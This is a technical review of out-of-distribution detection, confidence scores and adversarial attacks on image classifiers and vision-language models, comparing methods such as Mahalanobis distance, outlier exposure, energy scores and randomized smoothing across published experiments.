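Much of the remaining error arises because the most useful features for detection aren't known in advance. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist, so choosing the right ones requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will appear.

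The oracle is linear and uses only the final layer, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling its errors irreducible. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) found that combining Mahalanobis distances from several layers, instead of using only the last hidden layer, raised the average AUROC on near-OOD images from 0.79 to 0.96. However, the combination needs some unfamiliar examples to set its weights, and it mostly detects changes in equipment and image style. It did much worse on a new cell type photographed with the same scanner at the same institution.

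### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure changes the training instead of the score. To make the network spread its probability evenly on unrelated images, the outliers, it adds a second term to the loss:

L = (cross-entropy on familiar images) − (α/K) · Σ_k log p_k(outlier)

The second term is an average over the outliers, weighted by α. *AP-OOD* (2026) explains that developers can rarely find training outliers that fully represent those the network will receive, so they use a large and varied collection instead.

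Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on familiar classes in a new style, such as blurred or noisy photographs. This is a serious drawback because the network should still classify those images correctly.

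Results were better in the plant study. Fine-tuning an already trained classifier with 1,600 outliers raised the AUROC for cars from 0.48 to 0.87, while accuracy on familiar leaves stayed at about 93.5%. This does not contradict the loss that Li and colleagues found under covariate shift, because the plant study measured accuracy only on ordinary test images. Detection was still poor at a strict threshold, with an FPR@95 of 85% on flowers.

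Replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each disease raised the AUROC to 0.75 for cars and 0.79 for flowers, and it required no outliers in training.

### Adding a "none of these" class

The most direct remedy is to add a class for everything else and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it often misclassified hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

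By contrast, an extra class worked almost perfectly in the plant study. The AUROC was at least 0.999 for cars, textures and flowers, although none of the training examples came from these datasets. The two results are compatible because the plant study used 1,600 varied photographs instead of two narrow classes, and its network only had to distinguish close-ups of apple leaves from everything else. A leaf with an unknown disease would be a harder test, more like the hamster, but none of the three test sets contained one.

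### Bayesian methods and ensembles as data grow

Bayesian methods and ensembles lower confidence on inputs where plausible networks would disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty is about the network's parameters and shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data, there would be no uncertainty about the parameters, but some inputs would still be unfamiliar.

With the last-layer method of Kristiadi and colleagues, the limit on the top probability far from the data can rise as the training set grows. In the earlier example, if ten times as much data reduces the variance from 10 to 1, the limit rises from 0.73 to 0.96. If a hundred times as much data reduces the variance to 0.1, the limit exceeds 0.9999. Li and colleagues applied a method of this kind to a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the method got worse at detecting unfamiliar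 inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary classifier.

This argument applies only to parameters that the data can determine. If a feature is zero in every training example, no amount of such data determines its weight, and a Bayesian method's predictions remain uncertain for inputs where the feature is active. Similarly, separately trained networks can agree on all familiar inputs and still disagree on unfamiliar ones. The experiment used a single linear layer on fixed features, so it provides little evidence about ensembles of complete networks.

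### Larger models and broader pretraining

Broad pretraining may reduce the overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that using the top probability to detect unfamiliar inputs generally worked better in networks with higher ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data made a large difference. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better on ImageNet-OOD, but ImageNet-OOD takes its images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already seen its classes in pretraining, even though their final classifiers weren't trained on them.

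Increasing the network's size alone reduced the oracle's error slowly. With the largest DINOv2 network, its error on ImageNet-OOD, measured as 1 minus AUROC, was still above 5%.

Other evidence also favors broad pretraining. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that CLIP and DINOv2 beat networks trained only on ImageNet by a large margin. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on the test, as Rozumnyi and colleagues found in September 2026. They searched ImageNet's own validation set for mislabeled images and found 655 that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues compared these images with older benchmarks, using 21 scores on each of eight networks. These are four of the networks:

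| Network | NINCO, best score | ImageNet-OOD, best score | Mislabeled images, best score | Mislabeled images, top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 17.0% | 25.7% | 67.8% | 77.3% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% | 70.5% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% | 80.2% |

All values are FPR@95. On NINCO, the better pretrained networks cut the error by more than two thirds. On the mislabeled images, every combination of network and score accepted at least 64%, even though the researchers picked the best score after seeing the results. DINOv3-7B has 6.7 billion parameters, but its top probability was only slightly better than a ResNet-50's.

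The way these 655 images were selected makes them hard, because each one had already misled the people who labeled ImageNet. More than half show a close relative of a trained class. They also come from the same collection as the familiar images, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. The results are a fair measure of the hardest near-OOD cases, but not of the inputs a classifier would typically receive.

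### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

ImageNet covers animals, vehicles, furniture and food, so a network has to learn many features to classify it. Many practical classifiers see only one kind of image, such as tissue under a microscope. *Beyond the Class Subspace* argues that this makes the problem worse, and illustrates the argument with a linear model of two classes:

x = y·a + s

Here y is +1 or −1 depending on the class, a is the direction in which the classes differ, and s is variation unrelated to the class. Weights that respond to other directions don't help predict y, so a penalty on large weights removes them. In tissue images, for example, all classes share the typical stain colors, so representing those colors doesn't help the network tell the classes apart. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data only in directions perpendicular to a, the features and the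 top probability hardly change.

Medical results support this. Gutbrod and colleagues trained three classifiers and tested each one on near-OOD and far-OOD images. These are the AUROCs of the top probability:

| Familiar images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in tumor tissue | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Surgical instruments | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Brain scans | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The average FPR@95 on near-OOD images was 91.7%, hardly better than the 95% expected from guessing. The instrument classifier did worse than guessing on the far-OOD set, which consists of bowel polyps and eye surgery. Its mean top probability was 94% when it labeled robotic instruments from operations on pigs "grasper", compared with 79% when it gave familiar images that label. The features of these robotic instruments lay mostly near the "grasper" cluster, and Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to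 use this label for any instrument that doesn't clearly belong to another class.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* covers eight single-domain datasets, including satellite images, food and rocks. With a ResNet-50, the top probability had an FPR@95 of 51% on images from other domains and 73% on withheld classes from the same domain. (The paper defines FPR@95 with the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs reversed, so these values may not be comparable with the others here.)

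The same study shows where pretrained features help and where they don't. These are FPR@95 values for the Mahalanobis score on DINOv2 features, before and after fine-tuning the network on the single domain:

| DINOv2 features | Other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 22.3% | 68.3% |

The frozen features almost perfectly separate a satellite image from a tissue sample, but not one type of tissue from another. Fine-tuning helps detect withheld classes but makes the features less sensitive to other domains. The paper's remedy is to train the classifier to predict the part of the frozen features that doesn't distinguish its classes. With a ResNet-50 and the top probability as the confidence score, this lowered the error from 51% to 42% on other domains and from 73% to 67% on withheld classes.

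Pretraining also has limited use when the images are too specialized. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of industrial images, tested CLIP on a task with almonds. Without further training, CLIP classified only 20% of the familiar images correctly, and detectors based on it generally did worse than specialized methods.

### Whether the method answers the wrong question

Li and colleagues conclude from their tests that a classifier's uncertainty reflects how unsure it is about which trained class an input belongs to, while OOD detection requires determining whether the input comes from outside those classes. They argue that no adjustment to the score can fix this mismatch. They published the conference version as a position paper, *Position* (2025).

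How well the top probability detects unfamiliar inputs depends on how often the two questions have the same answer, so the distinction between them, though sound, does not imply that detection must be poor. The AUROC was 0.95 for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from scenes in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments, but close to 0.5 for near-OOD images in the medical tests.

Li and colleagues also reject using the density of the familiar data to detect unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 2, both with unit variance. Ranking inputs by the exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it wrongly flags very negative values as unfamiliar when they are rare but almost always familiar. A density model centered far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly but reaches 0.92, because it ranks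 inputs from left to right. Good detection depends on the ratio of the two densities, and only one of them can be estimated from the familiar data.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) argues that some apparent detection failures come from the benchmark. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos were the unfamiliar class. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

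The reply otherwise supports Li and colleagues. In 19 settings without this mistake, a linear classifier trained with unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The gap was small for memos, where the Mahalanobis score reached 0.94 and the classifier 0.99. It was larger for a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier 0.88. These detectors used features, not the top probability.

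The strongest support for the argument comes from changing the list of class names. CLIP and similar models compare an image with class names, so a user can add names from outside the trained list without retraining. Suppose a photograph of a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.26 to "electric ray" and 0.23 to "goldfish". With the temperature of 0.01 that Rozumnyi and colleagues used, "electric ray" gets a probability of 0.95. If we add "Denison barb" with a similarity of 0.30, the two original names together get only 0.02, and the detector rejects the image.

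Rozumnyi and colleagues tried this on the 655 mislabeled images with SigLIP2-g, a model of this type. The best score that used only the ImageNet names had an FPR@95 of 71.8%. When they added the correct names of all the outside classes, the FPR@95 fell to 6.0%, so the model's features already contained most of the necessary information. A real detector would not have those names. When they instead had a language model suggest 20 closely related classes for each ImageNet class, the FPR@95 was 51.3%.

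## Adversarial inputs and the confidence they receive

A classifier that distinguishes cars from trucks can be confident about a dog because the dog happens to have a feature that separates the two classes. In an adversarial input, someone has added such features on purpose. The classifier can then be more confident in its wrong answer than in its answers for most ordinary images.

### Why tiny changes are enough

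Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the gap between the logits of the right class and a wrong one is u·x + c. The vector u is the difference between the two classes' rows of the matrix V, and c is a constant. If a change alters each of the n input values by at most ε, it can reduce the gap by at most:

ε · (|u_1| + … + |u_n|)

No single value contributes much, but all n contributions can point the same way. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colors each, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. If the entries of u have an average size of 0.1, their absolute values add up to 307.2. One brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, so a two-class network with a logit gap of 1 can change as follows:

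| Largest change per value | Logit gap | Prediction | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Right | 0.73 |
| 1/255 | −0.2 | Wrong | 0.55 |
| 2/255 | −1.4 | Wrong | 0.80 |
| 4/255 | −3.8 | Wrong | 0.98 |
| 8/255 | −8.6 | Wrong | 0.9998 |

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because its contributions to the gap mostly cancel. If every entry of u has size 0.1 and each input value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the gap typically changes by about 0.17, compared with 9.6 in the worst case. A network that is stable under random noise can therefore still be very sensitive to changes in one direction.

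Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this linear explanation. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They measured the error rate on altered test images and the average confidence in the wrong answers:

| Network | Data | Largest change | Error rate | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 0.793 |
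| Maxout (piecewise linear) | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 0.976 |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 0.966 |
| RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 0.012 |

A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. The RBF network also makes many mistakes, but its average confidence drops from 0.606 on ordinary digits to almost zero. A softmax over ten classes cannot produce confidence this low, because its top probability is always at least 0.1.

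For one digit, Goodfellow and colleagues plotted all ten logits against the size of the change to the image. The plots were visibly piecewise linear, and the prediction stayed wrong over a wide range of sizes. Adversarial inputs therefore fill broad regions rather than small pockets. This, together with the similar weights that networks learn when trained on the same task, helps explain why an image altered to mislead one network often misleads others. When the maxout network and the softmax regression both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

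Training a maxout network on altered digits lowered its error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, so its confidence scores gave little indication of those mistakes.

### Objections to the linear explanation

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't explain why the margin is so small compared with the sum of the weights. High dimension alone does not make a classifier more fragile. As Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, u·x also grows with the number of pixels, so its ratio to that sum need not change. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both had an error rate of 2.7%, and misleading either one on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel.

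They also constructed a linear problem that has no adversarial inputs. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. A black right half has to turn gray before the image reaches the decision boundary, and a person would also place that image between the classes.

An alternative explanation for adversarial inputs is that the boundary tilts toward the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Suppose the training points of two classes lie near (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second coordinate is always zero. A classifier with logit gap x_1 and one with logit gap x_1 + 10x_2 give identical probabilities on all these points. The boundary is 1 away from (1, 0) for the first classifier but only 0.10 away for the second. Moving the point to (1, −0.5) leaves the first classifier's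 output unchanged, while the second gives the wrong class a probability of 0.98.

The two accounts are compatible. Tilting adds large weights that barely affect accuracy, and the linear arithmetic shows how much damage those weights allow. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularization limits the tilt in linear classifiers.

Another objection is that the network is not linear between an image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) computed exactly where the straight line between the two crosses from one linear region into another. The line passed through many regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction did. Using the slope at the original image to estimate the slopes along the line gave an average error above 250%.

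This refutes the assumption in its literal form, but small changes can still add up across many regions. If a share t_r of the line lies in region r, where the gap has slope u_r, the total effect of a change η is:

gap(x + η) − gap(x) = Σ_r t_r · (u_r·η)

The average slope along the line then replaces the slope at the starting point. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so they were more linear than ordinary networks. Describing the problem as networks being "too linear" is therefore misleading, because a linear network is safe around an image if it is nearly flat there and unsafe if it is steep.

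Later evidence is mixed on whether linearity helps cause adversarial examples. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites Krotov and Hopfield, whose work supports a role for linearity, and Tanay and Griffin, who object to the idea. In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran controlled experiments and named three major causes: linearity, the geometry of the classes, and the requirement that the probabilities add to 1.

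### Why a confidence threshold ranks altered images backwards

A softmax classifier's confidence is low only near a decision boundary. As an adversarial change to an image grows, the top probability falls until the image reaches the boundary, then rises again on the other side. Once the change has shifted the gap between the two classes' logits by more than twice its original size, the altered image gets a higher top probability than the original did.

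This example applies the shifts from the first table to four images with different margins:

| Original gap | Gap after a change of 2/255 | Gap after a change of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | −8.6 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −7.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −5.6 |
| 6 | 3.6 | −3.6 |

With two classes, the top probability depends only on the size of the gap between the two logits. After the smaller change, the original images mostly have larger gaps than the altered ones, so the top probability separates them with an AUROC of 0.75. After the larger change, all four predictions are wrong and the AUROC is 0.19, so a threshold on the top probability would reject original images and accept altered ones. The image that started closest to the boundary is now misclassified with the highest confidence.

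In October 2026, Kalita and Singh measured this on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They ran each network three times on different samples of 500 test images, for 42 runs in all, and used a standard attack that takes no account of any detector. These are the average AUROCs for telling ordinary images from altered or unfamiliar ones:

| Altered or unfamiliar images | Top probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Consistency | Feature movement |
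|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered by up to 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.366 | 0.723 | 0.829 | 0.914 |
| Altered by up to 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| Altered by up to 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.875 | 0.726 | 0.888 |
| House numbers | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.841 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.811 |

At the largest budget, an altered image has a higher top probability than an ordinary one in almost 98% of pairs. Hein and colleagues' plain CIFAR-10 network gave a similar result on adversarial images, with an AUROC of 0.034. The energy score does no better because it also comes from the logits, which the attack inflates. The same networks are much less confident about ordinary unfamiliar photographs, which seldom contain the learned features as strongly.

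The Mahalanobis score improves as the budget grows, possibly because larger changes push the feature vectors farther from the training clusters. Being far past a boundary raises the top probability, but a distance-based score can flag the input as suspicious.

The consistency score that Kalita and Singh study measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes to the input: a slight rotation, more brightness, noise, more contrast, blur and JPEG compression. It combines the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same with the average movement of the top probability. Feature movement is the distance the feature vector moves under the same changes. Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would beat the top probability on adversarial inputs, and it did in all 42 runs at every budget.

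### Ordinary errors, and attackers who know the detector

The top probability remains hard to beat for detecting errors on unaltered images. On the same 14 networks, it separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.904 for consistency. Only averaging the probabilities over slightly shifted and mirrored copies of each image clearly improved on this, with an AUROC of 0.939.

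Kalita and Singh explain why consistency adds so little here. Suppose a mild change moves the vector of logits by Δ, and class j overtakes the predicted class i. The difference Δ_j − Δ_i must then be at least as large as the logit margin γ, which implies:

γ ≤ |Δ_i| + |Δ_j| ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

If the logits move by a distance of 1, only images with a margin of 1.41 or less can switch class. The check therefore mostly finds images with small margins, which already rank low by top probability. It could still help if the logits of misclassified images moved farther than those of correctly classified images with the same margin, but in 84 runs with pretrained networks and a new last layer, the distance moved separated right from wrong predictions of similar margin with an AUROC of only 0.515. For the convolutional networks among them, the check also took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

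Noise is an exception among ordinary corruptions because consistency beat the margin on noisy images, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Average confidence on these images exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. This didn't lead to a general method, since a detector that combined consistency with confidence and was trained on other kinds of corruption gained only 0.002 on noise.

The detector also works less well when the attacker accounts for it. On four of the networks, Kalita and Singh tested an attack that also tries to keep the altered image's prediction stable under the six changes. With a moderate emphasis on stability and a budget of 4/255, 70% of the attacks still changed the prediction, and the AUROC of consistency fell from 0.81 to 0.67. With a strong emphasis, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks succeeded. In this test, an attacker could rarely both mislead the network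 and fully evade the check.

Stronger attacks might avoid this trade-off, and Kalita and Singh don't claim adversarial robustness. Their Mahalanobis and feature-movement results come only from the attack that ignores detectors, so these results don't show how well the scores would work against an attacker who targets them.

### Confident predictions on unrecognizable images

Adversarial inputs start as real images, but a search can also produce inputs that receive high confidence without starting from one. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, optimized images for high confidence without requiring them to resemble anything. Some of the images, whose pixels could vary independently, looked like static, while others consisted of regular shapes and patterns.

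| Trained on | Type of image | Median top probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Static | 0.9999 |
| MNIST | Patterns | 0.9999 |
| ImageNet | Static | 0.216 |
| ImageNet | Patterns | 0.881 |

The ImageNet network was about as confident about the patterns as about real photographs. Static was harder to optimize, but for 45 of the 1,000 classes the network still classified a static image with at least 99% confidence. The optimized images show that the regions of high confidence exist, but they don't show that a classifier will often encounter them.

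People couldn't recognize the patterns, but many contained a feature that distinguishes the predicted class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated such a feature, and removing some copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The network seems to respond more to individual features than to how they fit together.

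Confidence was lowest for cats and dogs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the softmax may be one reason. ImageNet has many cat and dog classes, so an image gets a high probability for one breed only if it doesn't also raise the logits of closely related breeds. Another possibility they mention is that the network is harder to fool about cats and dogs because it was trained on more images of them.

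Their main explanation is that a class's decision region can be far larger than the part its training images occupy, which leaves large areas of high confidence with no training images in them. Different networks share some of these areas. Images optimized for one ImageNet network got the same label from a second network of the same design 64% of the time, but both networks were at least 99% confident in only 6% of cases.

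Adding the optimized images to the training data as an extra class had mixed results. On ImageNet, the median confidence for patterns found by a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. On MNIST, a new search still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that some networks make confident predictions on random noise, without any search for adversarial inputs. They gave a maxout network 10,000 samples of Gaussian noise, and for 98% of them it gave some digit a probability above 0.5, with an average of 0.928. Softmax regression did so for 60% of the samples, and an RBF network for none. About half the values in such noise are negative, and MNIST images contain no negative values, so this result partly reflects how confidence grows far from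 the data.

### Moving the confidence without changing the answer

The top probability varies widely within a single decision region, so an attacker can change the confidence without changing the answer.

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, moved correctly classified images toward the boundary and misclassified ones away from it, without letting any image cross. To measure the damage, they ranked the predictions by confidence, computed the error rate among the most confident share, and averaged this over all possible shares. Here are the results for EfficientNet-B0, an image network with an ImageNet accuracy of 77.7%, when the attacker has full access to it:

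| Largest change per value | Average error rate among accepted predictions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% |
| 0.00005 | 8.1% |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% |

A random ranking would give 22.3%, and the worst possible ranking, with every error at the top, would give 55.8%. The largest change therefore reverses the ranking almost completely. If someone accepted only the 20% most confident predictions, nearly all of them would be wrong. Overall accuracy stays exactly the same, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

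The two smallest changes are well below one brightness step, so saving the image in an ordinary file would erase them. The attacker also needs to know which predictions are right. The researchers suggest the attacker could estimate this with another accurate network.

Averaging the probabilities of several networks gave only partial protection against adversarial inputs. When the attacker had no direct access to the target and used similar networks as stand-ins, input changes of at most 0.005 raised the average error rate from 7.0% to 43.7% for one ResNet-50 and from 6.4% to 27.9% for a group of five.

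Other attacks do not require the correct labels. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that raise or lower the confidence of every prediction. This damages any system that acts on the confidence values, such as one that sends low-confidence cases to a person.

In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (August 2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues extended the idea to models that answer questions about images. They changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 and saved the images as ordinary 8-bit files, requiring the model's complete answer to stay the same, character for character. They tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions, using seven measures of confidence. One measure was the probability of the answer's tokens, and most of the others came from the models'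 hidden states.

Before the attack, the median AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was between 0.72 and 0.83 across the 12 combinations of model and question set. Afterward, it was at most 0.09 in all 12. Of the 84 combinations of model, question set and measure, 83 had an AUROC below 0.5 after the attack, and the other had 0.52.

These figures assume that the attacker knows which answers are right. The researchers also tested an attacker who treats confident answers as right and doubtful ones as wrong. They ran this test on the two measures for which they had separate reference data. The median AUROC was between 0.29 and 0.44, so the ranking was still worse than guessing.

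The answer stays the same as long as each of its tokens keeps the largest logit, even if the probabilities change. To test whether the attack depends on such changes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues also required the full next-token distribution to stay close to the original at every step. About 62% of the effect remained. A measure based on hidden states can therefore change a great deal while the softmax output changes little.

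The researchers also simulated a system that accepts an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the system accepts 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack made the system accept 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. With one model and question set, accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After adjusting for how often the models are normally wrong, the researchers found that the system could do worse than one that accepts every answer.

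A separate model that judged the answers was more reliable only when the attacker had no access to it. All the main results assume full access to the answering model, so they apply most directly to models whose weights are public.

### Certified bounds on confidence

A certified bound limits how far confidence can move under any change up to a given size, regardless of the attack. The simplest bounds use the logit margin γ. If a change of length R moves the logits by at most L·R, an image with γ > √2·L·R cannot switch class. With two classes, its top probability also stays above 1/(1 + exp(−(γ − √2·L·R))). A value of L that holds for all inputs is often too large for these bounds to be useful.

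Kalita and Singh avoid L by measuring how far their six mild changes move the logits of unlabeled images. Their method then certifies new images whose margins are larger than the measured movement. At the 5% level, it guarantees that at most 5% of all images are certified and then switch class. The actual share was 0.02%. The method certified 23% of images, and the networks classified these with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for the rest. The guarantee covers only the six changes on images like those used for calibration, so it does not extend to adversarial inputs.

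Randomized smoothing covers all changes up to a given length. It classifies many copies of an image with different random noise and predicts the most common class. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax probabilities of the copies instead of counting votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a class has an average probability p, then after any change of length R that average is at least:

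Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives an upper bound. A change of 2/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 0.43. With σ = 0.5, this change cannot lower an average probability of 0.95 below 0.78. For a change of 8/255, the length is 1.74 and the guaranteed minimum is only 0.03.

The bound is tighter when it uses the individual probabilities as well as their average. An average of 0.55 could mean that every noisy copy gets 0.55, or that 55% of the copies get 1 and the rest get 0. In the second case, a small change to the input can push the average below 0.5. A bound based only on the average would allow the same drop in the first case, but Kumar and colleagues show that the average could not fall at all if every possible noisy copy had a probability of 0.55. In practice, the method checks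 only a sample of copies, so some uncertainty remains.

Certifying a smoothed classifier's predicted class does not certify the underlying network's confidence in that class. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) notes that confidence in a smoothed classifier corresponds to guaranteed robustness, unlike in ordinary networks, but it defines confidence as the share of noisy copies of the input that are classified correctly. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a two-class network that assigns 95% of the copies to the same class, each with a probability barely above one half. The predicted class is then very stable, although the network is close to undecided on most copies.

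The bounds also guarantee the ranking of two predictions if the changes to the images are small enough. Suppose a right prediction has an average probability of 0.95 and a wrong one has 0.60, again with σ = 0.5. The right prediction keeps the higher average probability as long as neither image changes by more than 0.35, which is equivalent to changing every value by about 1.6/255. Beyond that, the two ranges overlap and the order could reverse.

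Khanmohammadi and colleagues note that existing certified methods do not guarantee in general that correct and incorrect predictions remain separable when the predicted class stays the same. The bounds also start from the original confidence, so if the smoothed classifier gives an unfamiliar image an average probability of 0.95, the guarantee keeps that mistaken confidence high.

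## Scores computed from logits and features instead

Another approach replaces the top probability with a different score from the same forward pass. Some scores use the logits directly, and others compare the feature vector z with the features of the training images.

### Three scores from one set of logits

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the predicted class gives an identity that links the most common logit scores:

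log(top probability) = ℓ_max − log(exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

The last term is the energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for the top probability. Rearranging gives:

energy = ℓ_max − log(top probability)

The energy score is the largest logit plus an amount between 0 and log K. When the top probability is 0.9, that amount is 0.11, so the energy score and the largest logit are almost the same for confident predictions.

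| Logits | Top probability | Largest logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4, 4) | 0.9993 | 12 | 12.0007 |
| (8, 0, 0) | 0.9993 | 8 | 8.0007 |
| (8, 8, 0) | 0.4999 | 8 | 8.69 |

The first two inputs have the same gaps between logits and therefore the same top probability, but their logits are at different levels. In the third, a second class ties for first place, which halves the top probability, leaves the largest logit unchanged and raises the energy score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a difference of sign, since raising the other logits lowers the top probability but raises the energy score. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7, with strong features of both, can therefore have a low top probability and a high energy score. The high energy score is reasonable as a measure of how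 familiar the input is, but not of how likely the prediction is to be right.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues compared two familiar images from CIFAR-100. Their top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.998, but their energy scores were 32.5 and 14.1. The network ranked the true class of the second image 27th, so the low energy score accompanied an error, not an unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues had earlier given a similar example with a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number, which had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

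These examples are less persuasive than they look, because the top probability already ranks the two images correctly in both pairs. A wider gap between the two scores does not improve the AUROC or the FPR@95, so the comparison has to cover whole datasets. Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it against six sets of unfamiliar images. Energy lowered the average FPR@95 from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and the AUROC fell on textures and house numbers.

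### Whether energy measures familiarity

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is a better score because it is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. If the logits are interpreted as Grathwohl and colleagues propose, the energy score is log p(x) plus a constant, but that interpretation depends on their additional training objective. With cross-entropy alone, adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes the energy score but not the loss.

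The earlier example with two Gaussian classes is a counterexample. With the logits x and −x, the energy score rises from 0.69 at x = 0 to 10 at x = 10, where inputs are almost impossibly rare. More generally, for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance Σ and the usual linear logits:

energy = log p(z) + ½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant

The extra term, which cancels in the softmax, grows with the square of the distance from the origin, so energy can rise as the density approaches zero.

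Liu and colleagues also argue that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss pushes the true class's logit up in proportion to 1 − p_y and each other logit down in proportion to p_j. These changes add to zero, so the mean logit stays the same, and the energy score of a correctly classified example rises only because the gaps between the logits widen.

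The same cancellation occurs in the last layer's weights. Each gradient step changes the K weight vectors by amounts that add to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes their sum, and weight decay shrinks it. The mean logit is the dot product of the average weight vector and z, plus the mean bias. In a network trained with weight decay for long enough, the mean logit is therefore nearly the same for every input. With two classes and a mean logit of zero, the logits are γ/2 and −γ/2, so the energy score and the top probability both depend only on the margin γ, and they rank all inputs identically.

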